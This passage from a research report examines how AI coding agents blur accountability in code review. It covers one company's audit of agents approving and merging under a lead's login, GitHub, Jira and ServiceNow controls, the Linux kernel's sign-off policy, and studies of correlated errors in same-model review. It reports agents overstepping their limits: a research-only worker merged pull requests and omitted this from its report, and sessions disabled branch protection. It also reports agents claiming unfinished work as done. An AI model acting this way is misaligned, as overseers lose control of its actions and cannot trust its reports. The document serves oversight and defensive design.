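Merging the parts freely and checking the whole is a sensible design, but the history shows seven merges by the technical lead in under a minute, and nobody can tell whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as the parts. Approving a new revision often involves very little reading. GitHub dismissed 106 approvals in the last two periods because the code had changed, and one engineer said the effort of approving again was "close to zero" when only the branch had been updated.

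In another failure, on 16 October, just after the data cutoff, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a figure be fixed because it was wrong but would pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to supply it for one of them. A required-approval rule counts approvals regardless of the text beneath them, so a reviewer with a condition needs to request changes instead.

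Written instructions to agents had a poor record too. On 19 August a worker told only to do research and report back merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another. Its report left this out, so the team learned of it from a routine query. Manji turned mistakes of this kind into standing corrections, saved in files for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, a mechanism enforced 3 and partly enforced 7. The other 35 were only text, which an agent might not receive or follow.

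These weaknesses are not new, but agents made the practices behind them routine. People shared passwords and switched off controls for an afternoon long before agents existed, and a loop that merges seven pull requests runs just as fast when a person starts it.

### Limits of the audit

Manji directed the agents under study, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper. Claude helped with the writing and the data analysis. Most of the incidents embarrass the author, which counts in the paper's favour, but more embarrassing ones could be missing. Agents wrote part of the change log that dates some of the events, and that log wrongly listed the four merges of 1 October as passing. Manji used it only for dates and causes and checked every result of the merge test against GitHub's own records. Client confidentiality prevents release of the transcripts, so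 outsiders cannot verify that agent sessions submitted the approvals.

The evidence also comes from one company with three people, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. The survey had two respondents, and Manji is their manager. A larger firm might keep administrator rights away from the people who run agents, or might run agents under hundreds of logins. The 27% figure should not be applied to other companies, but any platform that identifies people by their login will also attribute an agent's approval to the person whose login it used.

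### Remedies

Manji's first proposal is to give each agent role its own identity on GitHub. The history then at least separates agents' actions from people's, and platform rules can treat the two differently. For example, GitHub does not count a developer's approval of a change they asked Copilot to make. This rule works because Copilot opens the pull request from its own account. If the same developer ran Claude Code under a personal login, no such rule would apply.

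GitHub's logs already record more about agents that GitHub can recognize. *Audit log events for agents* describes one field that marks the actor as an agent, another that identifies the session, and a third that names the person who started it. Only enterprise owners can use this view, and Bashi AI's plan did not include access to the audit log through GitHub's programming interface. Coverage has also been less complete for agents on developers' own machines. When GitHub released its controls for agents in February 2026, *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) listed fuller coverage of sessions in the VS Code editor and Copilot's command-line tool as future work.

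GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announces a July preview that lets companies send prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions, including those in VS Code, to an outside store. The store could preserve transcripts that would otherwise be lost, and a company can put it where the agent can't alter it. But the preview covers only Copilot, and if another company's agent calls GitHub with a developer's login, GitHub will presumably log the action as the developer's.

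Giving an agent a separate identity does not stop it from approving pull requests. According to Manji, the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The team can limit whose approvals count by listing only people in the code-owners file and requiring an approval from one of them. Agents could still review and comment, but their approvals would not meet the requirement. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that each line of the file pairs a pattern with its owners, so one line can assign every JavaScript file to one person and another can assign a whole directory.

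This works only if the list covers every path, including the file that contains the list, and if the people on it keep their logins away from agents. If Bashi AI had listed Manji as an owner and changed nothing else, all 71 approvals could still have counted. The rule would also have required a person to give more than 30 approvals a week, because Manji's sessions submitted 88 on the engineers' pull requests in 2.7 weeks.

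Agents must also be unable to change the protection settings. GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* lists an optional setting that stops administrators from bypassing the rules, but an administrator can switch it off, as Bashi AI's sessions showed. The only way to prevent an agent from doing this is to remove administrator rights from every account it can use. Someone must still hold those rights, and in a company of three that will probably be a person who also writes code and runs agents. A log of every change to the settings, with a reason for each, would at least let an auditor look for gaps.

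Even settings that nobody can change may permit more than a team expects. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub accepts a required check whose result is "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful", so an agent that can edit the test configuration might get a change merged on a check that never ran. Manji's test counts only "successful" results, and no required check in the study ended as skipped or neutral. GitHub can also apply rules to any pattern of branch names, which would have covered the stack. It can also require that someone other than the last person to push approves the final version. Manji is unsure whether this requirement would have caught any of the 71, because that depends on how GitHub treats an automatic branch update.

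These measures restrict who can act, but a company also needs a record of each decision to know who made it. Manji suggests putting the session's identifier in every review, but an identifier that the agent writes is only the agent's own claim. The record is credible if it comes through a channel that the agent can't use. The simplest way to do this is to have a person submit the approval from an account no agent can log in to.

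The person's approval also has to be specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of an email agent whose policy requires the user to approve the recipient and the exact attachment in advance. For code, the equivalent is an approval tied to one revision. Even then, as the paper acknowledges, a confirmation does not show what the person understood. Manji advises defining what an approval asserts. According to one engineer's description, an approval at Bashi AI meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line.

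Bashi AI has not tried most of these remedies. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist was in place during the study, which was the requirement that merge tools look up the specific check. Three days after the cutoff, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to introduce separate identities and several other measures before the auditor tests the controls. Manji also cites a public project that found the same problem in October 2026 and moved its agent to a separate identity.

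### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

Linux kernel developers have dealt with a similar problem by assigning responsibility in advance. A contributor ends the description of each change with a "Signed-off-by" line that gives their name. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The person submitting the change makes this declaration, whereas an approval comes from someone else.

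*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, currently specifies that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant that finds a bug and writes a fix must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

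The rule came from a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where Linux kernel maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch (a proposed change). According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

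The policy also asked contributors to disclose AI use in an "Assisted-by" line, but that part has since been dropped. At first the line had to name the tool and the model version. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the line because many people ignored it and nobody had settled what the information was for. Corbet (2026) noted in *coding-assistants*, when passing on Brauner's patch, that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches. The shorter form was in the Linux kernel documentation for a time.

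In October, Levin proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate carried the line, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that the change had support but had not yet been merged. The current documentation no longer asks for the line. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they ask for this in the cover letter for a set of patches instead of in the permanent changelog, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's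 *Corporate Linux* (2026).

The ban on agents signing off is a written instruction, like most of Bashi AI's corrections. Git, the version control program that kernel developers use, can add the sign-off automatically with whatever name the computer has on file, so an agent that broke the rule would leave the same line as its user would. The kernel's rule is better at settling who must answer for a patch afterwards. A contributor whose name is on a bad patch cannot excuse it by saying that an agent wrote it, because the contributor accepted full responsibility for it.

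Bashi AI could adopt the same principle and hold people responsible for every approval from their account. That would give them a reason to watch what their agents approve, but an auditor still could not tell whether a second person had looked at the work. Kernel patches record review in a separate "Reviewed-by" line, where reviewers give their names. The document on AI assistants doesn't mention this line.

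## When one operator's agents fill every role on a ticket

If every agent has its own account, anyone reading the history can tell which agent did what. But if one person runs several agents, their separate accounts can make it look as though several people checked the work. Ticketing systems make this easy to set up, because a team can assign an agent to each stage of a ticket.

### How a ticket workflow controls work

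A ticket workflow is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Jira, Atlassian's ticketing system, calls these moves transitions and lets teams attach rules to each one. Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* describes three kinds of rule. A condition limits who can make the move, a validator blocks it if the ticket isn't ready, and an approval step holds the ticket until a person agrees.

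At the company with the invoicing program, the workflow might look like this:

| State | Who may move the ticket into it | What other people conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Someone has reported a problem |
| Planned | The planner | Someone understands the problem and has chosen a fix |
| In testing | The author of the code | The author thinks the fix is complete |
| In review | The tester, once the tests pass | Someone other than the author has tried the fix, and it works |
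| Done | The reviewer, after approving the pull request | A second person has judged the change correct |

People act on a ticket's status without repeating the work behind it. When the ticket is marked "done", the support worker tells the customer the problem is fixed.

### One ticket and four agents

Suppose customers report that the tax on some invoices is too low. One developer, the operator, runs four agents, each with its own account and instructions. The planning agent finds that the program drops fractions of a cent and plans to round the tax on each invoice line to the nearest cent. The company's accountants add up the tax first and round only the total, but nobody has written this down in the ticket or the code.

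The writing agent carries out the plan. The testing agent uses the plan to work out the right answers for fifty sample invoices, and the new code's output matches all of them. The reviewing agent confirms that the code does what the plan describes, approves the pull request and moves the ticket to "done".

An invoice has three lines that each carry 10.5 cents of tax. The old program charged 30 cents. The new one rounds each line up to 11 cents and charges 33, while the accountants would round the 31.5-cent total to 32. The agents followed every rule in the workflow, since the agent that wrote the code neither tested nor approved it. Four people could have made the same mistake, but any of them might have known how the accountants round, or asked.

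Atlassian's *The future of Jira isn't just tracking work, it's delegating it* describes how a developer built four agents, for research, planning, implementation and quality assurance (QA), and assigned each to a column on a Jira board. Moving a ticket into a column started that column's agent. The developer read each result, saved it as a comment on the ticket and moved the ticket to the next column.

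This developer approved every transition, unlike the operator in the tax example. But the developer had also chosen the feature and built the agents, so no second person checked the work. The article calls the process one of the smoothest the developer had tried but doesn't report how many defects the QA agent found or missed.

### What separate roles still provide

A separate reviewing agent can start with a fresh context. When an agent has just written a fix, its context still contains its reasons for each choice, and these may make a mistake look sensible. A reviewing agent that gets only the ticket and the code has to judge for itself whether the code is right. Agents lose part of this benefit when they pass their conclusions along. In the Jira experiment, the saved comments gave each agent the results of earlier stages, so a mistake in the research could have reached the QA agent as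 established fact.

Separate roles also allow narrower permissions. A reviewing agent that cannot push code can't alter the change it is judging, whatever its instructions. ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments use to manage changes, offers a setting called role masking. According to ServiceNow's *Use the Analyze potential impact agentic workflow to assess a change request* (2025), the setting limits the privileges a group of agents has while using tools. Limiting permissions helps against an agent that goes beyond its task, but not against a bad decision by the operator, who may also control those permissions.

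The third benefit is that the reviewing agent has a different task. An agent told to look for faults may find some that the writing agent missed, and GitHub has evidence that additional reviewers help. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) reports that when the cheapest review setting, Lite, went from one agent to several, the average number of comments that developers addressed per review rose by 47% for high-severity findings, 31% for medium and 11% for low. The cost fell by about 8%.

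GitHub explained the reasoning in a post of 30 November, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a chance *p* of noticing a bug, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 60% chance each, two reviewers catch the bug 84% of the time and three catch it 94% of the time.

GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run of the same reviewer, partly because each model keeps missing certain bugs. Mixing models helped somewhat. On a benchmark built from GitHub pull requests, at $3 per pull request, the best single-model setup found 61.3% of critical bugs, while a combination of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model found 66.2%.

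These results support having more reviewers but provide little evidence about specialized roles. According to the same post, every review setting uses the same tools and prompt, so the gains seem to come from extra attempts and different models. To measure the agents' work, GitHub also uses an agent to judge whether developers addressed a comment.

The way a team combines several reviews also affects which problems it sees. In GitHub's example, three reviewers examine a change to a product catalogue. All three notice a time in the wrong units, two notice that renaming a product leaves old data in place, and one reports a crash that cannot happen. If the system shows only findings with at least two votes, it keeps both real bugs and drops the false alarm. But if only one reviewer had noticed a real problem, such as the accountants' rounding rule, the system would have dropped that too. GitHub's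 more expensive settings have another agent check the findings instead of counting votes.

### What one operator's agents cannot provide

More agents would probably not have saved the tax fix, because all of them would have worked from the same operator's instructions. A human tester often answers to a different manager, who may have told them to check invoices with the accounts department. Here the operator told the testing agent to compare the code with the plan.

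The process also lacks opposing interests, because the operator wants to close the ticket and nobody with a reason to keep it open instructs any of the four agents. Employees under the same deadline may not be much more independent, but a company can at least pick a reviewer from another team.

The agents also know much the same things. They can all search the ticket and the code base, but the rounding rule was in neither. They often run on the same model too, and may then share its errors. GitHub's middle setting, Balanced, uses three reviewers that all run on GPT-6.1 Sol. A reviewing agent on another company's model might catch different coding errors, but it would still compare the code with the wrong plan.

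### Review comments that Copilot resolves itself

On GitHub, people can mark a review comment as resolved once they consider it settled. An update GitHub announced on 11 September 2026 lets Copilot do this for its own comments. When Copilot reviews a pull request again after a new commit, it resolves the comments it judges to be addressed and leaves the others open. GitHub tells developers they can now rely on the open comments to show what still needs attention.

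There is a good case for this. Among colleagues, the reviewer who raised an objection is usually the right person to withdraw it, and is certainly a better choice than an author in a hurry to merge. GitHub also adds a note to comments that Copilot has resolved, so readers can see who made the decision.

But Copilot can write the fix too. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that sends a review comment to Copilot's coding agent, and another that sends several at once. A developer can press the button, let the coding agent change the code and have Copilot review the result. Copilot then resolves the comment if it judges the fix sufficient, so the developer can choose which comments to fix without ever looking at the fixes.

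Agent Merge, a feature that GitHub (2026) announced in preview for the VS Code editor in September, automates more of this. It prepares a pull request for merging by dealing with review feedback, failed checks and merge conflicts.

When people resolved these comments by hand, "resolved" at least meant that a person had chosen to close the comment. Now it may mean only that one part of Copilot accepted another part's work. If Copilot resolves a comment by mistake, people are unlikely to notice, because they have been told to look at the open ones. Such a mistake matters more in repositories that use GitHub's option to block merging until every comment is resolved. GitHub's announcement does not mention whether Copilot's own resolutions satisfy that rule.

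Microsoft made a different choice for Azure Repos, its other service for hosting code. *Updates to Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos* (Hellem, 2026) describes an option to resolve all related comments while committing Copilot's suggested changes. A person makes the decision, but does so before anyone has tested the new code, so "resolved" means only that someone accepted the suggestion.

Later readers would learn more from a recorded reason than from seeing only that a comment was resolved. In August, GitHub (2026) began letting people record why they are resolving a Copilot comment. "Fixed" and "Copilot misread the code" are both reasons to close a comment, but a reviewer would want to check different things in each case.

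### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Agents sometimes report a step as complete when it isn't. Customers can use Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, to change many Jira tickets at once, for example to find and close duplicates. Atlassian acknowledges in a public issue tracker entry, *Improve Rovo Chat reliability and validation feedback for complex Jira bulk transitions*, that Rovo may report success even when it has not moved the tickets. The requested change is for Rovo to report a step as complete only after Jira has confirmed it.

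The entry has one vote and gives no failure rate, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. In a more serious case at Bashi AI, an agent's report left out two merges that nobody had asked for.

In the Rovo case, anyone who opens the tickets can see that they have not moved. Another entry in Atlassian's tracker describes a safer failure, in which Rovo tries to move a ticket through a transition whose validator requires a comment. Rovo can't supply the comment and returns an error, so the user knows that something went wrong.

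A false claim that tests were run is harder to catch. Jira can confirm that an agent moved the ticket to "in review", but not that the agent ran the tests first. A validator can require text in a "test results" field, but an agent can satisfy it by writing "all 50 tests passed" without running any. To catch this, the team needs Jira to read the result from the system that runs the tests.

### What Jira and ServiceNow let agents do

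Agents in Jira can start work when someone assigns them a ticket, mentions them in a comment or moves a ticket into a particular state or column. Automation rules can start them too. UC Today, citing Atlassian's April 2026 results, reports that runs of these agentic automations were growing by 30% a month. Atlassian's *Introducing My agent sessions* describes agents running on dozens of tickets at once and identifies checking their output as a bottleneck.

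Atlassian argues in its guide to guardrails that instructions are not enough to control an agent and that the system around it has to enforce the limits. It recommends letting agents do low-risk work alone and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible. It also explains that adding an agent to a transition only determines when the agent runs, and that having a person approve the result takes a separate approval step. But in the guide's checklist for beginners, Atlassian tells teams to add the agent to a transition "so a person approves first". A team that followed only the checklist could end up with no approval step.

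By default, an agent in Jira acts on behalf of its user, which leaves the same gap in the record as a shared login on GitHub. Atlassian's *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue, the change history shows*, another tracker entry, describes a user who had Rovo change a ticket's effort estimate. The history showed the user as the editor and didn't mention Rovo. Teams can instead give an agent its own account.

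According to Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an agent in an automation uses the permissions of the person whose connection the automation runs on, no matter who triggers it. An employee with few permissions could therefore start an agent that has many more. Atlassian describes this as intended, because automations have to run when no user is present. It planned agent accounts as an alternative.

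Colleagues may also be unable to see what a ticket's state is based on. Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents* explains that anyone with access to a ticket can see that an agent has been triggered, but only the person who triggered it can see its output until they share it. Marking the agent's task as complete does not share the output. A reviewer could therefore receive a ticket from a testing agent and be unable to read what the agent tested.

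ServiceNow's agents cover much of the process for approving changes to IT systems. One set of agents helps employees create change requests. It runs only when someone starts it, unless the company turns on automatic triggering, according to ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection create standard change request*. Others look for conflicts between changes or identify the servers that a change could affect.

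ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI agents release notes* also describes an agent that lists pending approval requests, gives details about them and lets the user approve them in a chat. The user still makes the decision, but may base it entirely on what agents have written. The release notes describe a log that records each agentic workflow's steps and names the person supervising the workflow. An auditor could use that log to check whether the person who approved a change had also supervised the agents that prepared it.

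### What a state must be tied to

Other people can rely on a ticket's state only if they can find out who set it, which for an agent means both the account and its operator. The same developer ran the author and the reviewer of the tax fix, so a rule would have to compare operators, not just accounts, to block it. GitHub already has a similar rule: it doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change.

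The state also has to apply to a particular revision. GitHub can dismiss an approval when the code changes, but a ticket may stay at "in review" after a new commit unless the team adds a rule to send it back. npm, GitHub's service for distributing JavaScript packages, is stricter about releases. A maintainer can now release a group of packages with one approval, but according to GitHub's announcement, the approval covers only the exact packages and versions displayed when the maintainer gives it.

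The time of a review matters because the reviewing agent's instructions can change, as well as the code. An operator could tell the agent to ignore rounding, get an approval and then restore the old instructions. Hellem notes that Azure's audit log now records changes to Copilot's custom instructions for an organization or project. Someone who knows when a review took place can check the log for changes made shortly before it.

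Finally, the ticket's state needs evidence that the author did not produce. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a partial example. When a scanner reports a security flaw, Copilot writes a fix and reruns the scanner to confirm that the alert is gone before it opens a pull request. Copilot didn't write the scanner's test, so a pass is stronger evidence than Copilot's claim that the fix works. The evidence would be stronger still if GitHub reran the scanner as a required check, because the team would not have to trust Copilot's report of the result. Even then, the scanner could pass a fix that leaves the flaw in place.

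Copilot's reviewing agent can now run builds and tests, so it no longer has to rely on the author's claim that the code works. But rerunning the tests would not have helped with the tax fix, because the tests came from the same plan as the code. The company needed an expected total from outside the operator's process, such as one from an old invoice that the accountants had worked out by hand. For an invoice with three lines and 10.5 cents of tax on each, the expected total tax would have been 32 cents, and the new code would have failed the check.

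## When the reviewer shares the author's errors

In the tax example, the testing agent missed the rounding error because it worked from the same plan as the writing agent. Even when the plan is correct, an author and a reviewer can miss the same defect because both find it hard to see. This is probably more likely in same-model review, where both agents run on the same model. Same-model review may be common, since most AI reviews of agent-written code on public GitHub come from the product that wrote the code.

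### What a second look is worth

Suppose the author of a code change and its reviewer each overlook any given defect with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both overlook it with probability *p*².

To allow for shared errors, give the author a score of 1 for each defect overlooked and 0 for each one caught, and score the reviewer the same way. Both scores have an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the probability that both overlook a defect minus *p*². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation *r*, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Rearranging gives:

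probability that both miss = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

If the author and the reviewer each overlook a fifth of defects, *p* is 0.2:

| Correlation *r* | Defects that both miss | Share of the author's misses that the reviewer also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | one fifth |
| 0.25 | 8% | two fifths |
| 0.5 | 12% | three fifths |
| 1 | 20% | all |

If the author's and reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.5, three times as many defects get past both as when the misses are unrelated, even though the reviewer is just as good. GitHub's estimate that two reviewers who each have a 60% chance of catching a bug will together catch 84% of bugs assumes a correlation of 0. At 0.5, they would catch 72%.

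Better models help, but they don't remove this problem. If both agents halve their miss rate to 0.1 and the correlation stays at 0.5, the share of defects that get past both falls from 12% to 5.5%. But the reviewer still misses 55% of what the author overlooked, only slightly less than the 60% it missed before.

Companies rarely know their own *r*. Calculating it requires a list of all the defects, including those that both the author and the reviewer missed, and nobody has that list for real code. Researchers get around this by planting defects or comparing programs with a trusted reference.

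### The 1986 experiment

Much of the theory of shared errors comes from N-version programming, a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

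Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were unrelated. On two tests, eight programs failed. Similar teaching doesn't explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

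Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily, so shared misconceptions cause more of the faults that remain. Something similar may happen with pull requests, because required checks often run before anyone reviews the code. The reviewer then mostly sees the defects that testing missed, and these may be the ones most likely to come from misconceptions that the author and reviewer share.

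Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that later experiments also found that versions fail together. But it adds that in the 1986 data, when Knight and Leveson combined three programs and took the majority's answer, the result was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program.

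### Why some defects are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. For any one input, the programs of two programmers picked at random fail independently. Across all inputs, however, the chance that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus its variance, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

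The same reasoning applies to reviewers and defects. Suppose that 200 of 300 possible defects are so obvious that nobody misses them, and that each person who looks has a 60% chance of missing each of the other 100. On average, the author misses 60 defects, a fifth of the total, and a reviewer who has never met the author misses 36 of those 60. That is three fifths, the same as in the table for a correlation of 0.5, even though the two people have only the task in common.

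Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failures, because the risk of them varies with the input. In this example, the 0.5 is an average over 200 defects that don't need a reviewer and 100 that the reviewer usually misses.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to people who use different methods and so may find different things difficult. How often both people miss the same defect then depends on the covariance between the two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose the reviewer's method is weak on a different 100 of the 300 defects. The reviewer still overlooks a fifth of all defects but catches every one that the author overlooked. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues warns against simply assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

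Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this theory to finding faults in finished code, which is closer to review. They used data from an experiment with students trained in railway signalling. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs. Of the students whose results counted, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing what the program did. On average, readers missed 43% of the faults and testers missed 48%. Littlewood and colleagues used each fault's miss rates to calculate how many faults two people would leave behind:

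| Two people | Faults left | Faults left if misses were unrelated | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the code | 24.4% | 18.1% | 0.26 |
| Both test the program | 30.6% | 23.3% | 0.29 |
| One reads, one tests | 18.9% | 20.6% | −0.07 |

Individually, testers did worse than readers, but a reader and a tester together did better than two readers because their weaknesses were different. Readers missed 70% of the faults in the code that labels train routes, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. With only 16 faults, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the results show how much a change of method can help even when everyone has similar training.

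### Coding agents on the 1986 problem

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, covering five agent products and 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the next million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were unrelated.

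Using a different agent product reduced shared failures only modestly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found that the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same product (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different products (55%). These counts imply that 16 of the 21 programs that ever failed did so on the same 419 of the million inputs.

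Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.2.

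Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Voting can't correct the shared mistake when two of the three programs make it, and about a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 programs that failed identically.

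None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests had any failures. In this experiment, choosing the best agent would therefore have worked better than mixing agents, although nobody could have known in advance which agent was best.

The experiment covers one task, and each combination wrote only one program. The problem is also well known, so the models may have seen it in training. Most importantly, the agents wrote code and did not review it. A model that makes the circle mistake while writing may notice it when asked to look for errors, so these figures can't be used as the *r* for an author and a reviewer.

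### Models that agree on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models' answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

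This measure tracks whether two models give the same wrong answer, while *r* tracks only whether they fail on the same questions. The distinction also matters for review, because a reviewing agent that reaches the same wrong answer as the author will see nothing to object to. If it reaches a different answer, it at least has a reason to object, even if both answers are wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two. Choosing a reviewer model from a different vendor therefore does not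 guarantee that it will make different errors from the author model.

In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. That looks more like *r*, but it is probably too high, because an odd human rating would make both models appear to have made the same error.

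Shared errors can also make a model favour its own work. Earlier studies found that models prefer their own answers when judging, so developers often use a different model as the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. Nine models judged whether 39 models had answered 8,707 difficult questions correctly, without seeing the correct answers.

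Goel and colleagues measured how alike two models are by comparing the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. They subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show, then divided by the largest possible excess over that level. This adjustment matters because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions.

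All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice questions (51% of the time, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

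A judge can favour its own work without recognizing it, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Hiding the author's name from a reviewing agent would not fix this.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested code review. The bias may be smaller there because a reviewing agent can run the code it examines, while these judges could rely only on their own knowledge.

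### OpenAI's reviewer and its own model's code

The most direct evidence on same-model code review comes from OpenAI, which trained a code reviewer as part of the models behind Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, as separate tasks. By December 2025, the reviewer was examining every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

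OpenAI built the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some defects. The reviewer should report a problem only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking the report plus the expected harm of a false alarm. OpenAI reasoned that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Some of the defects it missed may therefore be ones it detected but rated too uncertain or too minor to report.

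Trębacz and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.1-Codex finds defects in code written by people and by Codex. They used problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, and they varied the amount of computation GPT-5.1-Codex could spend on each review. At every level, it found a larger share of the known problems in the human-written code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation. They report the results only in charts, without exact figures.

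One explanation is that the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. If Codex misunderstands how a library handles time zones, it may write a bug and then miss it in review. A person's mistakes have other causes, so Codex finds more of them.

The bugs in Codex's code may instead be harder for any reviewer to find. Codex can run tests and fix obvious errors before it submits a change, so mostly subtle ones remain. People and agents may also work on different kinds of tasks. Trębacz and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that the two kinds of code differ in how hard they are to verify. The effect of computation fits this explanation somewhat better, since more thinking should help a reviewer find a subtle bug but may do little to correct a false belief.

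OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the same two sets of code to a reviewer from another company. If that reviewer also found fewer of the problems in Codex's code, those problems would probably be harder to find in general. If it did equally well on both sets, shared blind spots would be the more likely cause.

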